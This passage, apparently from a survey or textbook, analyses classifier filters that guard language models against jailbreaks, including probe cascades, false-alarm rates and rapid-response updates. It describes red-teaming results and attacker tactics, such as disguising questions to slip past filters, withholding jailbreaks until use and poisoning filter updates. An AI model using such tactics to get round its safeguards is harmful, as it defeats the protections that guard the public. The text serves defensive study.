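Sharma and colleagues compared the trained filters with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a filter with an instruction alone, with written reasoning, or with 32 demonstrations. The trained filters stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run, partly because they are smaller. Current models may follow a written policy better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

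In the best-known result from this work, testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none of their reports showed it answering all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filters much cheaper. Their final system starts with a *probe*, which reuses the vector *h* that the protected model has already computed for each token:

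*p*(harmful) = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *w* and *b* are trained weights, and *σ* turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a separate filter with four billion weights. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system combines their scores to decide what to block.

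| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies (older design) | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads requests and replies together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

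The last row is based on one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts and the second row on two in 226,000, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A lack of reported flaws is also weak evidence of safety. No tester in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on every question for the system in the third row, but outside experts later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

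### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

As with injection detectors, most of a filter's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Let *q* be the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks. For every attack caught, the number of harmless requests blocked is

*f*(1 − *q*)/(*dq*).

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks and blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 53 for every attack it catches. Catching every attack would only lower that ratio to 50, but cutting false alarms by 90% would lower it to about five.

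At the same attack rate, Sangfor's gambling filter, with an F1 of 98.6, would block about 152 harmless requests for every attack it caught. The F1 score doesn't reflect this because attacks are far more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic. The real figure could be lower if the harmless requests in the test were unusually hard to classify.

Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of production requests, or 500 in a million. If 95 of those were attacks, the other 405 were harmless, or about four for each attack. The system keeps refusals this low by using two stages. The probe alone would flag 55,000 requests in a million, but a false alarm at that stage requires only some extra computing.

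### Who gains more from cheap adaptation?

A provider can protect every customer at once by updating one filter, while each attacker has to find a new trick. The update can also stop variants that nobody has tried yet, and a widely shared jailbreak gives the provider plenty of examples. Evading the filter may also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised a set of difficult science questions in two ways that get past older filters, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other.

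Filters help most when an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of many steps, where the attacker is assumed to have a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a trick that works on one question often works on the next. An attacker can also look up some answers elsewhere.

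The attacker, however, chooses when to attack and can keep a working jailbreak secret until then. If people use a new jailbreak 200 times a day, and the provider takes two days to notice it and another to update the filter, about 600 harmful replies get through. A careful attacker who needs only five replies may never be noticed. For instance, SESG's automatic search for new kinds of harmful content alerts staff only after it finds a group of at least 30 similar conversations.

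An attacker can also try to corrupt the updates. If a provider automatically trained its filter on whatever looked suspicious, someone could disguise harmless requests as attacks and teach the filter to block ordinary customers. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation in SESG partly for this reason, though it causes some delay.

Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single reply can cause serious harm. Rapid response suits hosted models and attacks that each do a little damage, because the provider can learn from early failures. For the most dangerous subjects, the provider needs a filter that works before the first attack, and training from written rules can produce one.
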